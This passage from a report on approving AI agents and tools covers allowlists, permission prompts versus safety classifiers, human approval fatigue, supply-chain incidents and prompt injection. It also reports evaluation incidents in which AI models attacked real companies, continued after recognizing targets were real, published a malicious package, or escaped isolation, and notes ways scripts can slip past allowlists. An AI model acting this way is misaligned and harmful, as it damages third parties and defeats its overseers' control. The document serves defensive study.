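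The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) describes the initiative's three parts as industry-led standards, community-developed protocols, and research on agent security and identity. NIST's cybersecurity centre has also started work on identity and authorization for agents, according to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026). This work may eventually produce a common way to name agents in allowlists.

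Even a perfect credential can establish only which agent is acting, for whom, and with what delegated authority. An agent that has just obeyed a prompt injection, for example, still has its genuine credential. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* separates what a credential establishes from any claim that the agent is reliable, and *Before the Tool Call* separates it from permission for a particular action.

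Payments are a partial exception. Under the Agent Payments Protocol, a user signs a mandate, which the agent presents to the payment service as proof that a person authorized the purchase. The mandate resembles Hardy's unforgeable ticket, and it lets the service check the purchase as well as the agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes the protocol as the only current approach that moves towards a verifiable chain of authority back to a human.

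### Agents that start agents or write tools

An approved agent may start other agents to share its work, and none of them will have been reviewed. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that agents can now assign permissions to themselves and to other agents. If a new agent uses its parent's credential, a service that checks identity will identify it as the parent. If it gets its own credential, somebody has to decide whether the parent's approval covers it. An allowlist that names products doesn't settle this, because the new agent may be the same product with different instructions.

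A list of tool servers applies only when the software loads a server. An agent can write a short script and run it as a command without loading one, so the list doesn't cover that case. Claude Code also skips its allowlist and blocklist for servers that run inside the application that started the session.

Rules about commands can help, but their effects depend on other rules. GitHub's sample settings let Copilot run a project's tests without asking, but require a person's approval for each edit to the source folder. If an administrator relaxed the approval requirement to save time, the agent could write any program into the tests and run it under the approved command, even though each rule would look reasonable on its own.

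Adding an agent that can do these things to an allowlist in effect approves everything it might create within its permissions. Limiting what an agent can reach is therefore more dependable than limiting which agents and tools may run. GitHub lets administrators require Copilot to run commands and local tool servers in a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files and networks a program can use. If the sandbox blocks access to the customer database, a script the agent has just written can't reach it either, provided the administrator has also stopped users from turning the sandbox off.

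A sandbox on the developer's computer doesn't contain remote tool servers or agents run by other companies. For those, the organization has to limit the credentials its agent can pass on. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends giving an agent credentials only for the specific action it is about to take, and authorizing each tool call separately. A new agent would then inherit few credentials, but every action would need its own decision, instead of a single decision about whether to admit the agent.

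## Experiments on people and classifiers approving tools and actions

An agent that needs approval for every action may require hundreds of decisions a day. Coding agents have usually left these decisions to the user, with a permission prompt that shows the proposed command and waits for a yes or no. Some products now use a classifier instead, which here means a language model that allows or blocks each action. In one large experiment, a classifier did far better than people at deciding on the same commands.

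### One dangerous command among routine prompts

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the experiment. In auto mode, Claude Code checks actions with a classifier instead of asking the user. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

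The testers blocked 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of the same set (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 dangerous commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The other figures in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
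| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the person and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, so adding the person would have raised the share stopped by only about half a percentage point over the classifier alone. People blocked 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5.2% of those it missed, where their help would have been most useful. Commands that get past the classifier seem to be harder for people too.

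Early in a session, testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts they blocked about 5%, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is a natural explanation for the drop, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through fastest from the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing of the dangerous command at random.

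The design could understate how careful people are. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and people who know that a computer holds nothing valuable may approve a command they would never allow on their own. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the results can't show whether a few careful people would catch most of them or everyone would catch some. Anthropic was testing its own product. It published the results in the announcement that made auto mode the default, and didn't include the list of commands.

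These are good reasons to doubt the exact figure of 13.6%, but they probably can't explain the whole gap. Even if people were three times as vigilant on their own projects, they would block about 41%, less than half the classifier's rate. Anthropic also doesn't report how many safe commands people and the classifier blocked in the experiment, which is a more serious problem because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

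### Why people approve

Researchers found similar behaviour long before AI agents, and *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) summarizes some of this work. Böhme and Köpsell found in 2010 that people tend to accept consent dialogs that look like familiar boilerplate. Felt and colleagues found in 2012 that few people paid attention to or understood the permission screens shown when they installed an app. But Akhawe and Felt found in 2013 that how well a security warning works depends strongly on its design, so better prompts might help.

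In an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions about an agent's requests. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the filename look fine, so an approval prompt that shows only the last step gives the reviewer no reason to refuse.

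With a conventional prompt, people approved 55.0% of the harmful requests. That fell to 43.3% when the prompt included the exact details of the action, and to 32.5% when it also included the user's original instructions and a log of what the agent had done. A fourth version combined the same facts into a statement of what the action would do, and approval fell to 24.2%. That last drop could be due to chance, so the clearest benefit came from giving people more information. The median decision time rose from 16 seconds with the conventional prompt to 33 with the fourth version, and approval of harmless requests fell from 91.7% to 85.8%.

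Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people who did not work in software supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading recent bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. People who had to approve or block every action blocked 59.6% of these seven on average. Some of the actions they allowed may have been sensible, since most people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which counted as one of the seven. Excluding that call, they blocked about two-thirds.

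| Experiment | Harmful or unrequested actions | Share that people blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session, among routine prompts | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, statement of consequences | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

The most likely reason for the differences is that bad requests were common in the two smaller experiments, so people had reason to stay alert. Reviewing requests was also their main task, whereas Anthropic's testers were trying to get coding work done. Yan described each action in plain language, which is easier to judge than a line of code. Real work with a coding agent is closer to Anthropic's conditions in all these ways.

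In another of Yan's groups, a model reviewed each action first and either allowed it or referred it to the person. The model referred all seven unrequested actions, along with three legitimate ones. People still approved the unrequested actions 46% of the time, so a good classifier may achieve little if it only asks the user. Claude Code's auto mode instead blocks the action and lets the agent look for another way. It returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

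People seem to judge their own attention poorly. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of software practitioners, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a controlled study, 36 people programmed with an agent that sometimes made mistakes without any visible sign of failure. When they missed these mistakes, they were often highly confident. Yan's participants likewise reported feeling in control whether or not their approval method worked well.

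### Choosing a tool server

People also struggle with the earlier decision of whether to install a tool. In *Beyond the Protocol*, Song, Shen and colleagues (2025) built a mock registry of 13 MCP servers, four of them malicious. They asked 20 people, mostly researchers, students and developers, to choose servers for an agent that plans trips. The participants chose about three each, and 15 of them chose at least one malicious server. Three servers picked at random would include a malicious one about 71% of the time, so the participants appear to have done no better than chance.

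Song and colleagues then revealed that four of the 13 servers were malicious and asked the participants to find them. One person found all four and eight found none. The average was 1.15, slightly below the 1.23 expected from picking four servers at random. Expertise seemed to help. The six participants with a security role found 2.2 on average, compared with 0.7 for the other 14, although six people are too few for a reliable estimate.

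One of the malicious servers used an attack in which a server behaves well until people trust it and then changes. Only one participant could explain how the attack worked, even after learning which servers were malicious.

At least 14 participants said that star ratings, verified badges and similar signs made them more trusting. To test whether that trust was warranted, Song and colleagues submitted a server to three real registries, with documentation stating that it simulated malicious behaviour. All three accepted it, and one labelled it safe to use. The server contained no harmful code, so a scanner that checks only code could reasonably have passed it, but evidently nobody had acted on the documentation.

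### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic first offered auto mode as an option, and the launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, recommended using it in isolated environments. By November 2026 it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Auto mode's errors therefore affect many people who never chose it.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that auto mode combines a fixed allowlist with case-by-case review. The allowlist lets the agent read and search files, and a second rule lets it edit files inside the project. Most other actions, including commands, go to a classifier. Its fast first stage gives a yes or a no and leans towards blocking. If that stage flags an action, a slower second stage reasons about it before deciding.

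The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. It also doesn't receive the text of web pages or files the agent has read, which makes it harder for an attacker to influence. But this means the classifier sometimes can't determine where the agent got a detail, such as the name of a job to cancel.

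On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's employees, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the safe ones. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5%. The full classifier would therefore block about one in every 250 safe actions, and the agent can usually find another way to continue.

Anthropic measured misses separately and found that the classifier let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorized, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. With only 52 cases, the true rate behind the 17% could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. These figures come from an earlier test than the 1,053-tester experiment, so the 0.4% and the 89% may not describe the same version of the classifier.

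In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the change's history. Anthropic found no rewording of the classifier's instructions that fixed this without doing more harm than good. The company says auto mode can't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and it repeated similar advice when it made auto mode the default. The testers in the experiment were ordinary users in the middle of other work, so their results don't contradict this advice. A specialist who sets aside time to check one important change might do much better.

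Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A grading model found harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested, and that were of at least production-level severity, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. But users chose which mode to work in, and they may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so it can't show how often serious harm occurs in either mode.

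### Tests by other companies

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks and kept others back for a second test. Anthropic's improved classifier caught about half of the held-back attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The 7% is probably somewhat too low, because it includes attacks that Anthropic had seen while improving the classifier. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) confirms the work but gives no miss rates, so these figures come from Anthropic alone.

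Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to compare Claude Code with OpenAI's Codex. Trajectory Labs prepared 72 prompt-injection scenarios and tried each one ten times on every model. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. The success rate was 5.83% against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review, OpenAI's equivalent of auto mode.

Most of the difference seems to come from the models. With all checks off, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time against the Claude models and 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto mode therefore had almost nothing to stop, while Auto-review cut successful attacks by more than two-thirds. The test provides little evidence of how well auto mode would protect a more vulnerable model.

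The result of zero successful attacks in 720 attempts is also less certain than it appears, because the ten attempts at each scenario are much alike. If we count only the 72 scenarios, attacks might still work in up to about 4% of similar ones. Willison (2026), an independent developer, wrote that he would like more independent confirmation and suggested testing an attack hidden in a third-party software package. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the comparison.

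*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) presents OpenAI's own data. Codex runs most actions in a sandbox, and Auto-review checks only those that need to leave it. In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 720 needed a check, and each would have prompted the user under manual approval. Auto-review denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and asked the user about the other three.

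Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of actions that users had approved, so it would wrongly block at most about 0.9% of such actions, and fewer if users had approved some they shouldn't have. It denied 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went too far. OpenAI's headline figure for prompt injection is 99.3%, but a footnote gives 90.2% when the test includes deletions and data tampering. OpenAI says many of the extra misses were not very serious. Trębacz and colleagues didn't test people on the same harmful actions, so their data can't confirm Anthropic's comparison. They also warn that testers had misled Auto-review into approving commands.

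### Harder tests by academics

No one seems to have independently repeated the 1,053-tester experiment, but two academic teams have tested auto mode and found much less favourable results. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but its limits were not, such as how much to delete. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far. One reason was that auto mode allows edits to project files without consulting the classifier, and these edits made up 36.8% of all the actions that changed something.

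The classifier also did no better than chance on the 160 actions it did check, blocking 29.7% of those that went too far and 31.9% of those that didn't. Ji and colleagues made the tasks ambiguous on purpose and tested an early version, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. But people do give vague instructions, and Anthropic's own analysis of the classifier's misses points to the same difficulty in working out what the user has agreed to.

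*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined a different weakness, which is that a person or classifier shown only a command may be unable to tell what it will do. For example, a common command for clearing out old build files carries out whatever instructions the project's own files contain. It might delete only temporary files in one project, but the source code as well in another.

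Wu and colleagues prepared 102 tasks with harm hidden in this way, each with a harmless twin that used the same command. Harm occurred in 71.6% of the dangerous tasks without any approval and in 62.7% with auto mode, which also blocked 3.9% of the harmless twins. On a broader benchmark of 682 tasks, the rates of harm were 19.7% without approval and 14.8% with auto mode. These tests ran auto mode's rules with one of OpenAI's models as the classifier, and the runs without approval used different software around the agent, so the results don't precisely measure what Claude Code's users get.

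The researchers' own system, Caper, runs each command in a sandbox first and gives a model a short report of what happened. If the model rejects the command, Caper undoes the changes. When Wu and colleagues used Caper in place of auto mode's classifier inside Claude Code, the rate of harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9% on the hidden-harm tasks and from 14.8% to 10.0% on the broader benchmark. The report also led the model to block fewer harmless commands. In a separate setup, the same model blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins without the report and 1.0% with it.

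Caper can't undo an email or a payment, so it has to block network access during the trial run. An attacker could also write a program that behaves well whenever it detects a sandbox, which neither benchmark tested. Still, Caper makes the reviewer's job easier, because the reviewer can see what a command did in a trial run instead of having to predict what it will do.

### Rules that users write for themselves

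Users can write their own allowlists to get fewer prompts, but Anthropic's usage data suggest that these lists often protect very little.

| Claude Code users in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Permission prompts that users approve | 97% |
| Proposed plans that users reject | 39% |
| Active command-line users who have written a rule allowing some commands | 49.5% |
| Users who have turned off prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for commands | 62% |
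| Interactive sessions that start with permission checks off | 25% |

Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. OpenAI's Auto-review, which isn't subject to fatigue, also approves about 99% of what it checks. The rejected plans are more informative because they show that users do push back when an agent asks what it should work on. But plans may need changing more often than commands, so the contrast is only suggestive.

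The content of the rules is stronger evidence. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow any command that starts an interpreter such as Python, which permits nearly everything. It is unclear whether these are shares of all active users, in which case almost everyone who writes rules has written one this broad, or only of those who have written a rule, in which case about half have. OpenAI found that a "sizable minority" of its own staff had also written very broad rules, including one that let Codex start another copy of itself with all checks off.

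These lists are so broad because users typically add a rule in the middle of a task to stop an interruption. The commands that interrupt them most are therefore the most likely to be listed, and for programmers those include interpreters. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a lasting preference, which is a reason for software not to turn it into a permanent rule.

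Auto mode ignores the broadest rules while it is on, though Anthropic acknowledges its list of dangerous patterns is incomplete. Turning off prompts altogether is more obviously risky. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the command. Some reports involved both.

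Yan also tested a third group, who set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action before the simulated day began. They blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions than people who approved every action individually. Yan assigned some of this group without randomization, but the result was similar among the participants assigned at random.

This is partly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which put off the decision until the agent made its request. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that reached them. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, 133 had a person's approval and 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

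Some of the categories were too broad for a blanket rule. A rule against spending money would have blocked the airport ride the user wanted as well as the lounge pass she didn't. But "never" would have been the best choice for private information, since none of the requested tasks needed it, and only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never" there. They had to write the rule without knowing what the agent would ask for. An administrator can avoid this problem by trying a proposed rule in audit mode first.

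## Incidents in which something approved did the harm

The experiments on permission prompts measured bad decisions, but an approval that was reasonable at the time can also lead to harm. Reported cases fall into five groups, by where the failure lay: the supplier, an update, the approved item's credentials, the instructions it received, or an agent's own conduct. Several cases belong in more than one group.

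### A supplier that lost control of its signature

Bit9, an American security company, sold allowlisting software that used Bit9's own digital certificate to recognize legitimate programs, according to Silicon UK. Every customer therefore had, in effect, a publisher rule that accepted whatever Bit9 signed. Intruders gained access to the certificate and signed malware with it, which reached at least three customers. Bit9's software let the malware through, and other security tools caught it later.

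Bit9 said it had failed to install its own product on "a handful of computers" (KrebsOnSecurity, 2013), and the intruders got in through unprotected machines. They first broke in during July 2012, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Malware Found Matches Code Used Vs. Defense Contractors in 2012* (2013), about seven months before Bit9 disclosed the theft.

If customers had approved each file by its hash, the software would have blocked the malware as an unknown file, but they would also have had to approve every Bit9 update. A vendor questionnaire would probably have missed the problem unless it included a question about how many of Bit9's own computers the product covered. The most direct protection would have been to keep the signing certificate inaccessible from ordinary office computers, but only Bit9 could do that. Bit9 later shared the hashes of the malicious files, which customers could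 put on a blocklist to counter the allowlist rule that had let the malware run.

### Updates that bring in something new

Many US government agencies had approved Orion, a SolarWinds program for monitoring and managing computer networks. The Russian Foreign Intelligence Service hacked Orion in the SolarWinds attack, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Cybersecurity* (2022). The intruders had been inside SolarWinds' network since as early as January 2019, HSToday reports. They didn't have to steal a certificate, because they altered the process that turns the company's source code into a finished product, and SolarWinds itself added a valid signature to a malicious file on March 24, 2020. Customers who updated Orion between March and June installed the file, according to Tenable's *Solorigate*.

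SolarWinds did not find the malicious code until December, almost nine months after signing it. It had investigated two customer support cases that it later thought might be related, but found nothing either time, according to GovCIO Media's *SolarWinds Provides Update on Major Hack Amid New CISA Venture*. The attackers had removed their code from the build system in June, as *SolarWinds' News Timeline* (2021) records, so anyone inspecting it that autumn would have had less to find.

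Checking signatures and hashes would not have protected customers, because the malicious file was the supplier's genuine product. An administrator who followed the advice to check a patch's signature and then add its hash to the allowlist would have approved it. Deeper review also looks unpromising, since the company that wrote the software had full access to it and still failed to find the malicious code.

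An allowlist of the outside addresses Orion could contact might have cut the attackers off, even though the malicious program was already running. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, describes how an infected Orion server first contacted the attackers, sending information about the organization it was in. Orion needed wide access inside the network, but it presumably had to reach few addresses outside.

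Withdrawing an approval can also be slow. SolarWinds announced on January 26, 2021, that it would revoke the certificate on March 8. It had signed other products with the same certificate and had to re-sign and re-release them. A customer who removed SolarWinds from a list of trusted publishers would have blocked those products along with Orion.

A smaller case in September 2025 involved the same weakness in postmark-mcp, an unofficial MCP server that let agents send email through the Postmark service. Its first 15 versions worked as described, but the next secretly sent a copy of every email to an outside address. An allowlist would have kept the change out only if its entry specified one exact earlier version. A reviewer would have been right to approve that earlier version, since its code did not yet contain the harmful line.

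### Credentials that approved tools hold

A tool usually needs a credential to connect to company data, and anyone who steals that credential gets the same access as the tool. Over about ten days in August 2025, attackers used tokens stolen from Salesloft, a supplier of sales software, to copy data from the Salesforce accounts of hundreds of organizations. These organizations had approved a connection between Salesforce, where they kept customer records, and Drift, Salesloft's AI chat assistant. Because the tokens were genuine, the attackers would have appeared to be Drift when checked against a list of approved applications. Organizations could have limited the damage by letting Drift read fewer records, or by accepting its tokens only from Salesloft's network addresses.

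The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 was far more expensive, and one of the exchange's own AI tools played a part. It began in June, when an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets, the systems that hold cryptocurrency, downloaded a compromised developer tool. The engineer wanted a popular AI coding tool, clicked a malicious advertisement and got an altered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing other software (Landymore, 2026, *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*). Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers had already learned what the engineer worked on and who his colleagues were.

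In September the attackers contacted a second engineer through a genuine job platform, posing as a project director at a company that did not exist. After several interviews he downloaded a coding test containing malware onto his work computer, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026). Binance's security software failed to detect the malware.

On October 20 the attackers used that computer and Binance's internal AI tools to reach the devices of two wallet engineers. On one device they found a token that let its holder deploy software on Binance's servers, as EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) reports. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that signs transfers. Within four minutes they had taken 233 million units of one currency from five wallets,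 and the theft totaled about $6.3 billion. The FBI blames North Korea, which denies responsibility.

The Security Alliance estimated that the attackers had been inside Binance's systems for about eight weeks before the breach (EconoTimes, *SEAL Dates Binance Intrusion to September, About Eight Weeks Before Breach*, 2026).

In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that the only new element was the victim's AI tool, not any AI the attacker had. The other steps were a tampered installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission, and Segal says none of them needed a model. His company sells software that looks for suspicious activity during video calls, so he stands to gain from concern about attacks that use fake interviews, but the published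 sequence of events supports him.

If he is right, the theft is stronger evidence about credentials than about AI. The attackers might have reached the two engineers' computers some other way. Landymore's headline also overstates the role of AI coding, since Binance dealt with the June infection and the attackers got in again through the job interview. But Binance rebuilt its internal AI tools afterwards, along with the wallet system, which suggests that it considered the tools part of the problem.

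An allowlist of AI tools would not have stopped the attack, because Binance's own tools would have been on it. A vendor assessment would not have stopped it either, because there was no outside vendor to assess. With a catalogue of approved coding tools, the first engineer might not have searched the web for one. For cases like the second engineer's, Segal recommends running unfamiliar code only in a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user can delete afterwards.

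Narrowing what the credentials could do would probably have helped most. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published on October 30, reported no evidence that anyone had stolen the wallets' private keys. The attackers didn't need the keys, because they could submit withdrawals to a service that was allowed to sign them. If that service had accepted only transfers that matched a customer's request, much like the payment checker described earlier, it might have refused theirs, unless they could also forge the requests. Human reviewers would have had to check each transfer before it was signed, since four minutes left little time to react.

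### Instructions that reach an approved agent

In July 2025 Amazon released a version of its Amazon Q coding extension that contained a prompt an outsider had slipped into the code. The prompt instructed the agent to delete users' files and cloud resources. Amazon withdrew the version and said an error had kept the prompt from working and that no customer resources were affected.

This was a genuine update from a major supplier, so an allowlist based on trusted publishers would have admitted it. A scanner for known malware could easily have missed it, because the harmful part was a prompt in ordinary English for an agent that users had already approved. Fixing an exact version would have kept the prompt out only for people who hadn't yet updated. Even if the prompt had worked, an agent without permission to delete cloud resources could not have carried out that part of it.

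An operator's instructions can also do harm when nobody has tampered with them. Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills with "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. In four incidents between January and July 2026, the prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that built the exercises.

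The prompts also did not limit where Claude could look for the information. When it could not find its fictional target, it found real companies instead. Anthropic thinks Claude probably would not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly stated which systems belonged to the exercise.

### Agents that went too far

Bad instructions explain how Claude reached real systems, but the models also differed in how they behaved once they got there.

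| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a company that shared its fictional target's name, and reached several hundred rows of live data | Recognized that the company was real and continued |
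| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed | Concluded that it was in a simulation and continued |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually recognized that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic discovered the first three incidents, the earliest from April, on July 24, 2026, the day after it began reviewing 141,006 test runs. It started the review only because OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the affected organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The fourth incident took place in January, but Anthropic missed it in its first search, so it went undetected for about seven months.

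No list of permitted models would have prevented any of this. Anthropic built the models, knew exactly which versions it was running and had chosen them for the tests, so a hash of each model's files would have matched. Any list that allowed the tests had to include the models being tested. Reviewing the models first would not have helped either, because these tests were part of the review used to decide whether a model is safe to release.

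A deeper review of the test environments, including a check for internet access before each exercise, would have helped a great deal. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended, and it now sets requirements for partners that run unreleased models without the usual cybersecurity safeguards.

McKerchar, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, an article for the security company Sophos, likewise sees these cases mainly as failures of containment, which established security practice already covers. Two other incidents suggest that containment is necessary but not enough. OpenAI's models had escaped from an isolated environment by exploiting an unknown flaw, and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that in a separate test,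 the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorized actions online. Checking whether the machines were offline would not have helped in that case.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment, meaning how well the models' behaviour matches what their developers intend. By September it had concluded that the models were also at fault. It had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the original record, editing the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but attacked about as often as before until the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 was more responsive, continuing much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

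The choice of model therefore makes a limited difference. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these rates because the newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI, has agreed to investigate the incidents.

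Checks on individual actions might have stopped most of the attacks. Anthropic tested its existing safeguards on the three main incidents and found that the cybersecurity classifiers that accompany Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and the classifiers from Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two. Monitors that read the model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. This supports auto mode's practice of withholding an agent's explanations from the classifier. But Anthropic was testing its own products on three cases it already knew about.

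One of the 15 systems that installed Mythos 5's package was a security company's scanner, which routinely downloads packages from PyPI, the public registry for Python software, to check them for malware. Anthropic believes the scanner treated those packages as safe to install, so the company had in effect approved the whole registry, though it had not chosen this package. The package took the company's credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get further into the company's systems.

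PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour. If the 15 systems had waited a day before installing anything new, none would have run it. Such a delay does little harm for most software, though it postpones urgent security fixes. It would not have stopped the SolarWinds update, which went undetected for months.

### Attacks that never became incidents

All these cases became known because a control failed. When an allowlist blocks a malicious tool server, usually the only trace is a line in a log, and the organization may never learn that the server was malicious. When a reviewer rejects a supplier that later has a breach, news reports name the supplier's customers but not the organization that rejected it. A collection of incidents can therefore show how approval fails, but not how often.

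Successes sometimes become public, generally when somebody benefits from describing them. In December 2020, after the SolarWinds attack became news, Palo Alto Networks announced that security software it sells had stopped attackers from running another tool on one of the company's own SolarWinds servers. The example shows that checking behaviour can work after an approved program has turned out to be harmful, but customers whose security software failed in the same situation had no reason to advertise it.

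Binance said that it had stopped 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026, according to Constantin. Many of the 57 may have been crude attempts, and the one that succeeded cost billions of dollars, so the 98% success rate is a poor measure of Binance's defences. Outsiders would probably never have heard about the infection that Binance caught in June if the theft had not happened.

Harm that nobody notices is missing from the record too, which makes approval look safer than it is. Anthropic's incidents would have gone unnoticed if it had not searched its old records. Unusually, the total number of runs is also known. The first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The rate among tests with the faulty set-up must be higher, since many of the 141,006 runs may have been properly isolated. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from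 other kinds of work, and found no further cases as serious.

An organization could make a modest estimate of what its allowlist prevents by logging every refused request. Whenever a registry or security company reports a malicious package or tool server, staff could search the log for earlier attempts to install it. Each match would be an incident the list probably prevented. To measure how much the list blocks unnecessarily, staff could also count the refused items that turned out to be harmless.

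## A worked calculation of workload and missed risk

An organization without such a log can still make a rough estimate from published rates. The arithmetic is only multiplication and division, so anyone can redo it with their own figures. Researchers have measured some of the inputs, but the others are assumptions.

### Hours of review

The hours a review team needs equal the number of items, times the number of versions it reviews per item, times the hours per review. Dividing by 1,700 hours, an assumed working year, gives the number of staff.

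| What the team reviews | Reviews a year | Hours each | Hours a year | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors an average organization assesses | 951 (survey) | 40 (assumed) | 38,040 | 22 |
| All of its vendors | 2,642 (951 divided by 0.36) | 40 (assumed) | 105,667 | 62 |
| Every listing added to ClawHub | About 127,500 (from growth over 91 days) | 1/3 (assumed) | 42,500 | 25 |
| Items that one company's staff request | 1,000 (assumed) | 1/3 (assumed) | 333 | 0.2 |
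| The same items and all their updates | 28,000 (partly measured) | 1/3 (assumed) | 9,333 | 5.5 |

The vendor figures come from ProcessUnity, which reports that the average organization has nine staff for this work, not 22. Nine people could spend only about 16 hours on each vendor per year. Organizations may overstate the time an assessment takes, or they may not assess every vendor each year. In addition, 43% of organizations outsource part of the process.

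ClawHub grew by a net 31,776 listings in 91 days, or about 349 a day. Reviewing them at 20 minutes each would take 116 hours a day. By early July the registry was adding about 205 new listings a day, which would still take 68 hours a day to review.

An organization only needs to review those its own staff request. If people at a large company ask for 1,000 different skills and tool servers a year, the first reviews take a fifth of one person's time.

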